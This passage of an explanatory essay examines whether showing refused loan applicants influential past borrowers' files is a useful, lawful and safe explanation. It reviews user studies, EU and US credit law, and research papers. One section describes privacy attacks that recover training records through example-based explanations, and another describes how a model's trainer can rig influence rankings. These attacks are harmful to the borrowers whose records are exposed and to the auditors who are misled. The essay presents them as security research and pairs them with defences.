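| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% (heat map) |
| Tweets | 43.7% | 70.4% (marked words) |

Examples lost only for tweets, where the nearest ones could seem unrelated to the text in question. They did well elsewhere partly because the competing explanations were weak. The heat maps for sounds and heartbeats were adapted from methods designed for photographs, and sometimes they highlighted silence or a flat stretch of the recording. The researchers also left out tables of data, which they thought simple models usually handle, so the study doesn't cover anything like a loan file.

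Jeyakumar and colleagues say that their results show which methods appeal to non-experts and do not show that any method is superior. Their account of why heat maps lost supports this caution. For a photograph of an aeroplane, a heat map may highlight the sky because the classifier relies on it, which people find unconvincing because they think the plane is what matters. They don't object in this way to a second photograph of an aeroplane, although it probably has sky in it too. If the heat map is accurate, people vote against it because it shows them a weakness in the classifier that they can't see from the example.

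The heartbeat result is even more surprising, because examples won 85% of the comparisons although the researchers doubted that ordinary people could read a heart trace. They therefore supplied the correct diagnosis in the questions that checked whether participants were answering seriously. Anybody can see that two traces have the same shape without knowing which part of the shape is a sign of disease. Recognising the resemblance may feel like understanding the diagnosis, but the display does not show whether the model relied on the same resemblance. Loan files could be even more persuasive, because everyone can picture a borrower who fell behind with the payments.

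One reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem, according to the meta-review NeurIPS published in 2020 when it accepted the study for its machine-learning conference. The objection is fair, because participants could decide for themselves whether "better" meant truer, clearer or more useful. They also did not have to use the explanation they picked, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preferences did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help.

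Preferences still help predict whether people will look at an explanation. This matters because an explanation can't help a doctor who has no time to open it, and the developers in the interviews mostly used explanation tools that worked out of the box. A bank that explains a refusal by sending applicants ten files can reasonably ask whether they would read the files, but it would need a different study to learn whether they understood the refusal any better afterwards.

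### Whether judging by past cases seems fair

Liking a matching photograph is one thing, and accepting a decision based on a stranger's record is another. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people about imaginary decisions that had gone against someone, including a refused loan, a missed promotion and a frozen bank account. They compared four styles of explanation:

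- a similar case from the training data;
- a list of how much each detail counted;
- the changes that would have altered the decision;
- statistics on people of the same age, sex or income.

In one scenario, an insurer denies Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, its cheapest premium. It tells her about Claire, an earlier customer aged 38 with much the same driving habits, who had an accident the following year.

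Nineteen people came to the laboratory and thought aloud about 15 decisions each. Several objected in principle to explaining a decision by another applicant's case. One said that a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Another pointed out that nobody knew why an earlier borrower had defaulted, and that he might have become terminally ill. This is a shrewd complaint about single cases, because readers wonder what happened to a named person with a history, and the bank's file seldom records it. But another participant assumed that the system had looked at many more people than the one it mentioned.

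Two online experiments then measured these reactions. In one, 325 people saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In the other, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each using a different style. They thought the process less fair and the factors less appropriate when the explanation gave a similar case than when it stated what would have changed the decision. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome less deserved.

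An applicant usually gets one explanation from one bank, so the experiment with a single style of explanation is closer to his situation. The experiment comparing styles matters more to someone who has tried several lenders. It also suggests that people may accept a similar case as an explanation until they see that the bank could have told them something more useful. But Binns and colleagues wrote all the explanations themselves, and they acknowledge that differences in length and format may have affected the ratings.

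In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four styles on a real model that predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, based on their race, age, the seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and any juvenile record. Each of 160 online workers rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. Because the model used so few details, many defendants had exact matches in the training data. The case-based explanation gave the number of these matches and the share whose outcome agreed with the prediction.

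Participants rated this style of explanation slightly less fair than the list of how much each detail counted (p = 0.06) and the group statistics (p = 0.08). Neither difference reaches the usual 0.05 threshold, and both appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on race and machine learning. The written comments are more useful, including one participant's objection that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

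That participant had a point. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, the explanation contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the exact matches had the outcome that the model predicted. For another 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports either prediction. Participants could notice such cases only because the display counted the matches on both sides, which a list of ten influential files may not do. Dodge and colleagues treat these cases as a limitation of case-based explanation. Small groups of matches can mislead by chance, but the model was also right only about two-thirds of the time. An explanation that makes people doubt such a model may be working as it should, so a low fairness rating does not count against the explanation.

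Another part of the experiment supports this reading. For some defendants, changing the recorded race would have changed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions less fair than the others, and the gap was widest when the explanation stated that a person of another race would have had a different result. Case-based explanations also seemed to widen the gap compared with explanations that listed how much each detail counted, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Reactions also depended on people's own views. The participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor, about a third of the total, did not rate the model trained on the racially biased data as less fair than the corrected one.

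### Describing the whole training set

An explanation can also describe the training data without showing any individual's file. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed a page of questions and answers about how a system's data was collected and labelled, whom the data described, its recommended uses and its known problems. They revised the page after interviewing 17 people, then tested it with 27 others, nine of whom had some training or experience in machine learning.

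Each participant read about four imaginary systems. Two of them, one that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions, were shown to have small, unbalanced samples and past problems. The other two, one that assesses university applications and one that identifies speakers, had data that looked fairly balanced. Median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. Median fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5 respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28.

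The result is encouraging because trust should fall when the data are poor. But the systems with poor data were always the bail and facial-expression ones, which people may distrust more anyway. Anik and Bunt also had no group that saw the systems without the page, so the scores do not show how much the page changed anyone's mind.

The interviews fill some of this gap. Twenty-two participants said that the contents of the page had affected their trust, and some reasoned well from them. One imagined a rejected student from India learning that only 1% of the training cases came from there, which would give the student reason to doubt the model. Others reasoned less soundly. One lost confidence on learning that paid online workers had processed the data, having expected a clever algorithm. The remaining five participants' trust rose simply because somebody had provided an explanation. People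 who react this way would trust a bank more for handing over ten files, whatever the files contained.

Four of the nine participants with machine-learning experience thought the page would be more useful to people like themselves. The others rarely reported trouble understanding it, but people can misread a page without noticing. In a companion paper, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) call for objective measures alongside questionnaires. They also note that participants were playing a role and had no experience of the systems.

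A description of the whole dataset cannot explain why a bank refused one applicant. Six participants said that such a description was not enough even to judge whether a system was fair, and three of them wanted to know how the system reached its decisions. The description could still be useful alongside a list of ten files, because it would show the applicant whether the bank's data contain thousands of borrowers like him or only a handful.

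### What the makers of tools claim

Some toolmakers already offer examples to people without technical training. A credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a toolkit from IBM, gives each person involved in a loan a different kind of explanation. The data scientist who checks the model gets general rules. The loan officer, who makes the final decision, gets past cases. The customer learns which details led to the result and which missing ones would have changed it.

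The officer's cases come from ProtoDash, a method that selects people in the training data who are similar to the applicant and have the same label. It does not measure how much these people's data influenced the model's decision. If the label is the recorded outcome, an officer who is considering a refusal will never see a similar borrower who repaid, the kind of case that helped Chen and colleagues' participants resist wrong predictions.

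Jeyakumar and colleagues released the program behind their study as a free library called ExMatchina. They describe example-based methods as an attempt to relate a case to the training data that contributed to the decision. But ExMatchina only looks up the nearest examples, so that description could mislead its users. OLMoTrace's developers and those of the Steerling language model are more careful and do not claim to measure influence.

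Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that displaying training data can expose the people it describes. Blacking out a borrower's name may not hide who they are if the file still gives an unusual job and a small district. Altering those details would protect the borrower better, but could also remove what made the file relevant.

The credit tutorial includes a way to avoid this problem altogether. Its data come from real homeowners who applied for credit against the value of their homes, and one of its models for the data scientist is a rule short enough to memorise. The rule predicts late payment in either of two situations:

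- the applicant's external risk score, on which higher is better, is 75 or lower, and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory credit accounts;
- the score is 72 or lower, and the applicant has more than 17 such accounts.

This rule is right for 69.7% of the test cases. A longer formula, which adds up points for 36 simple conditions and measurements, is right for 72.6%, which makes it more accurate than the neural network in the part of the tutorial where the loan officer sees similar borrowers. A bank could therefore use the formula to make its decisions and show the officer exactly how many points each of the applicant's details added or took away.

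## What the law asks of an explanation, and whether examples meet it

In both the European Union and the United States, a refused borrower has a right to learn something about the reasons, but the law requires different things of the bank in each. Legislators wrote these rules without training data attribution in mind, so one has to test the ten loan files against wording meant for other kinds of explanation.

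### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Her case led to an important ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

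The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the firm to give CK this information. The firm objected that doing so would reveal a trade secret, and in 2019 it lost in court. The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The firm had told her nothing more since the judgment, but the city thought it had done enough and declined. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose.

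The expert asked for CK's data, the formula, the value the firm had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of other people's scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The information the firm sent CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's account was false. It reasoned that a right to information would be useless if a company could satisfy it with incorrect information. It asked the Court of Justice whether CK had to be able to verify the explanation, and what should happen if she could do so only by seeing other people's data.

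The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. It had to let her understand which of her personal data it had used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it had used them. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

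The Court did not order the firm to give CK the list of other people's scores. If a company believes that the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or third parties' personal data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

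The ruling is less clear about verification. When asked about it, the Court restated the duty to explain and added that a person's right to check the accuracy of her own data comes from a different part of the same article. It did not say that CK must be able to test for herself whether the explanation accurately described the firm's procedure. In practice, an authority or a court would probably have to test it for her.

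### Ten files under the European rule

Ten old loan files would be a poor answer to a request like CK's. They contain other people's data and do not show the applicant which of his own details the bank used or what rule it applied to them.

A bank could reply that the phrase "logic involved" is broad. The Court of Justice read it as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles, and accepted that there are many kinds of logic. This argument works best for a model that decides by comparing cases, such as Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes. If the bank refuses applicants when most of their ten nearest borrowers defaulted, it has to mention those borrowers to describe its procedure honestly. But it could tell an applicant that eight of the ten had defaulted, and explain which of his details placed him near them, without giving him anyone's file.

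The phrase "real, tangible examples" in paragraph 45 of the judgment concerns the significance and expected consequences of the processing, which the law treats separately from its logic. One such example would be that a phone company might refuse someone a contract because of a low score. The Court took the phrase from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, and it noted that the Vienna court had not asked about consequences. Someone defending the list therefore can't use the passage to argue that past borrowers' files explain a score.

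Blacking out the names would not settle whether a bank may disclose the files. The Vienna court asked whether a company must disclose third parties' data in pseudonymised form. The Court of Justice set no general rule and said only that companies should, where possible, communicate personal data in ways that do not infringe other people's rights. A bank that gives ten files directly to an applicant decides alone whether doing so infringes those rights, although the ruling assigns that decision to an authority or court.

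The right also applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover a loan refusal if a loan officer genuinely weighed the application. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

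US law requires less explanation but specifies its content more exactly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, points out that the lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

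The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains the duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

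The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average applicant. Suppose a bank awards points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points, and an applicant scores 155.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
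|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 25 | 70 | 60 |
| Income | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Years in job | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 28 | 35 |

Existing debts are the top reason by either method. Income hardly matters when the applicant is compared with people who just passed, but it is a clear second reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants. The law therefore allows some of the ambiguity found in influence scores, where the ranking depends on the comparison chosen. Both methods also use other people's records to select the reasons, although the notice names only details of the applicant's own case.

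The ten-file list fails this test because a past borrower's file, although it shaped the model, is not a factor that the bank scored when it assessed this application. The list would fail even if every influence score were correct. Another federal law requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score. Under the commentary, a lender that discloses those factors has still not given its reasons for refusing the loan. Since disclosing the factors behind one input to the decision is not enough, disclosing the files behind the model is unlikely to be enough either.

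A lawful notice may explain very little. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An applicant who reads that the age of his car counted against him may reasonably wonder what this has to do with repaying a loan. The lender could tell him, from past records, what percentage of earlier borrowers with old cars had defaulted. That percentage would supplement the required reason as well as ten individual files would.

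The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, in 2022, it said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second concerned the agency's sample notice, a checklist with entries such as "insufficient number of credit references provided". The CFPB said that lenders using AI could not tick an entry that did not accurately identify the reason for their decision. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

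The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit statements about algorithms but left the regulation's duty to give reasons in place. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate, specific reasons, though it is uncertain how firmly regulators will enforce this.

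One of the changes does affect how an applicant could use a list of files, because Regulation B no longer recognises claims that a neutral policy has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. Files showing that a model had learned to penalise a mostly Black district would be weaker evidence under this law than before, unless the applicant could show that the lender meant to use the district as a proxy for race. Cooley notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on unequal effects.

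### The EU AI Act and the British guidance

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, confirms in its notice *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A refused borrower could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86 even if a loan officer had made the final decision.

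He cannot do so yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the original starting date. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment entered into force six days before that. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on its original proposal, explains that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk.

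Some lending models may remain outside the rules for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use on the new date, the amended Act covers its private operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Banks retrain lending models on new data, and it is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant design change.

When the right takes effect, courts will have to decide what the "main elements" of a decision are. The phrase most naturally means the considerations that counted for and against the applicant, which a list of past borrowers does not contain. Those borrowers' files might be relevant to the system's role if, for instance, the bank showed them to the officer who made the decision.

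The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closer to asking for training data. Its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, describes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, responsibility for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. In a "data explanation", the organisation tells a person what data it used in their case and what data it used to train and test the model.

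This is closer to the page about a whole dataset that Anik and Bunt tested than to a list of ten files. A bank could follow the advice by describing where its loan records came from, which years they cover and how it checked them, without saying which records affected this refusal. The guidance is not binding law, and Parliament changed the underlying rules on automated decisions in 2025.

### The applicant, the loan officer and the auditor

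The laws give the applicant information so that he can use other rights. In the European case, the Court said that CK needed an explanation to express her view and contest the decision. For that purpose, an applicant mostly needs his own data and how they affected the decision. Training records could help him if one of them was wrong, but he could rarely tell this from a record with the name removed.

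Past cases are more useful to a loan officer than to a customer, so IBM's credit tutorial gives them to the officer rather than the customer. Under the AI Act's postponed rules, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, and comparable cases could help them do so. But the comparison alone is not a sufficient explanation for an American applicant. When a person makes the decision, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons that relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. An officer who refuses a loan because the applicant resembles ten defaulters must name the details that make the applicant similar to them.

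Data records matter most to an auditor, who wants to know whether the bank's explanation is true and whether the model should be used. An auditor can compare the recorded defaults with the original accounts, look for groups that the data barely cover, and retrain the model without suspect files. Influence scores help identify which files to check first, as they did with the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data. An auditor needs the whole training set and a record of how the bank trained the model, so ten files chosen for one applicant would be too few.

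Public authorities can also obtain material that an applicant cannot. The GDPR lets a data protection authority demand all the personal data and other information it needs, and binds its staff to professional secrecy. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can ask the national market surveillance authority for documentation kept under the Act, and that authority must request it from the provider or the bank if necessary. These bodies can ask for the documentation in machine-readable form, which helps when the training set is large.

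### What a displayed file gives away

Giving the files to applicants exposes the borrowers in them. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured this risk for a tool that shows the training examples with the largest influence in either direction. They first tested membership inference, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The UK regulator had already named such attacks as a threat in its draft guidance on auditing AI.

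A tool that displays training examples makes it trivial to find out whether a person's record is in the training data. With most other explanations, an attacker has to infer this from indirect signs. Someone who knows a neighbour's finances could submit them as a loan application and see whether the tool displays the neighbour's record. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the neighbour borrowed from this bank, and perhaps whether he repaid.

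Shokri and colleagues tried this with logistic regressions trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 2,000 hospital records and 2,000 records from a dataset on income. They submitted every training example as a query and counted how many appeared in their own explanations.

| Training examples | One shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Photographs of birds | 64% | 84% | 86% |
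| All hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Patients under ten | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| All people in the income data | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people in the income data | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Black people in the income data | 9% | 16% | 19% |

Unusual examples are often the most exposed because they tend to have more influence. This conflicts with one purpose of explanations, which is to protect minorities from unfair models. The pattern has exceptions, as the last row shows, and some of the groups are tiny. For example, children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four records in each sample of 2,000.

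The researchers then tried to recover records they did not already have. Random queries worked badly because the same few influential examples kept coming back. After 1,000 queries that each returned ten examples, they had found about 3% of the hospital records and less than 2% of the photographs. They did much better when they used the reported influence scores to calculate which inputs the known examples would not affect, because querying those inputs had to return new examples.

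This attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, but only about 92 of the 2,000 income records and 81 of the hospital records. The results differ because the number of features limits how many examples the attack can find. The model represented each photograph by 2,048 numbers, while the income and hospital records had 104 and 127 features. A short loan file is more like the income records, so the photograph result is a poor guide to the danger for a bank.

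A simpler attack works better on short records. The attacker submits a recovered record as the next query, submits the five examples that come back, and repeats the process. The largest group of records that all led to one another averaged 167 people in the income data and 228 in the hospital data, about a tenth of each, and the attack typically recovered slightly more than that. Most of the income records could not be found this way because they never appeared in another record's explanation.

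These experiments used small datasets. As the training set grows, the share of records that reveal themselves falls slowly, but their number rises. Recovering the whole set of photographs would have taken an attacker more than three million queries, about 2,000 for each photograph, and a bank that explains only real applications would surely notice. The membership test is the more realistic danger because it needs only one application.

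Relative influence improves the list by keeping the same outliers from topping it every time, but it could make the exposure worse, because applicants would probably see the files of many more borrowers.

### A ranking the bank can choose

The bank also has an interest in what the list shows. It might not want an applicant to see loans it should never have made, or a regulator to see that most of the influential files come from one district. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tested whether whoever trains a model can arrange its influence ranking in advance.

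The crudest method would be to make up the scores. An auditor who can submit test cases could detect this without seeing the training data, because the formula for genuine scores gives them a mathematical structure that invented scores would probably lack. Yadav and colleagues therefore altered the model without changing the data or the formula. They searched near the honestly trained parameters for others that would rank a chosen training example first while changing the model's accuracy as little as possible.

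They did this for logistic regressions on three sets of photographs, with 50 randomly chosen examples from each. They moved 64%, 88% and 74% of these examples into first place while keeping the model's accuracy within three percentage points of the original. When they let accuracy fall by up to 5.7 points, between 85% and 94% of the examples reached the top. Examples that already ranked very high or very low were the easiest to move. They also proved that some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression would rank near the top.

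The scores in this experiment measured influence on a whole set of test cases. A bank might find it easier to improve the list for one applicant, since it would have to change the ranking for only one query. But it uses the same model for everyone, so changes that improve one list could make another worse. Nobody has tested how many individual lists a bank could improve at once.

A second manipulation needs no search. Multiplying all the parameters of a two-class logistic regression by the same positive number makes its predictions more or less confident but never moves one across the 50% line, so accuracy stays the same while the influence scores change. Yadav and colleagues applied this to three datasets used in fairness research, including one of German credit applicants. They fed the altered scores into a procedure that reweights training data to make a later model fairer. The gap between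 groups in how often those later models gave a favourable prediction was up to 16% larger than with the unaltered scores.

A list from an altered model is probably inaccurate, even if the bank has applied the formula correctly to the model it really uses. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the altered parameters are not at one. If an auditor retrained the model honestly without the top-ranked file, the result would be close to the original, unaltered model, and the change that the score predicted would probably not appear.

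### When several lenders train one model

Banks can also train a model together without pooling their data. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The server may then score how much each participant contributed, for instance to divide payments. An applicant or a regulator might want to use the same scores to find out which banks' lending histories influenced a refusal.

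Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* how one participant can inflate its score. The attacker adds a small number of artificial training examples from classes that are rare or absent in its own data. It adjusts them in every round so that its changes are of ordinary size and point in the direction the shared model is already moving. The attacker then looks like a plausible participant that seems to supply something the others lack.

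The experiments used ten participants, three sets of photographs and three kinds of neural network. The attacker ranked last in all nine combinations without the attack, and between second and seventh with it. In the most successful case, the attacker's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the shared model's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%.

Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy, which slightly overstates their results. Accuracy changed by less than three points in most combinations, but it fell from 64.5% to 60.1% in one and rose from 70.1% to 77.2% in another. A participant whose artificial examples improve the model has arguably contributed something, but the participant's score would still mislead an auditor who took it to measure the importance of their real records.

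A standard filter against suspicious updates almost never caught this attacker, because it removes changes that lie far from the rest and this attacker's changes lie among them. On a combined measure of how many attacks a detector finds and how many of its alarms are right, the filter reached only 0.00 to 0.01. Picking one of the ten participants at random would have reached 0.10. Gao and colleagues report that no defence designed for such scores exists yet.

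### Checking a list without publishing it

The Court of Justice's solution is to let an authority or a court see the records in the applicant's place. This protects the other borrowers, and an authority can hire experts to test an explanation that the applicant could not. But the process is slow. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. This approach seems better suited to occasional audits than to every refused loan.

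A bank that still wants to show files can reduce the risk by showing fewer. Showing one example instead of ten reduced the share of hospital records exposed from 75% to 33%, which is still high. Withholding the influence scores would block the attack that recovered the photographs, but not the membership test or the attack that resubmits recovered records. The bank could also limit the number of queries, or replace the files with a summary of what they have in common.

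Shokri and colleagues mention differential privacy as a way to cap what a model leaks. The usual method adds random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record hardly changes the range of models that training could produce. This also limits the leave-one-out effect. The stronger the privacy guarantee, the less any one file can have contributed to the refusal, although a large group of files may still have a substantial combined effect. The guarantee covers only the model, so it doesn't protect a borrower whose file the bank then displays.

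Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences against manipulated rankings. The first is to check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. This should expose both of their manipulations in a logistic regression, which has a single minimum. The check is less useful for neural networks, because a model that nobody has manipulated could fail it if training stopped early.

Their second suggestion is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bank would first publish a kind of digital seal on its training files. The seal reveals nothing about the files but no longer matches if anyone alters them. The bank would then prove that it produced the model by running the stated training procedure on the sealed files, and an auditor could confirm this without seeing any borrower's records. If the auditor is allowed to see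 the records, keeping complete training logs would serve the same purpose more simply, because the manipulation is hard to detect only without access to the training process.

Neither the proof nor the logs can show that the files are correct. If the bank recorded a default that never happened and then trained its model honestly, the proof would be valid and the influence score might be accurate. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the file with the borrower's actual payments.
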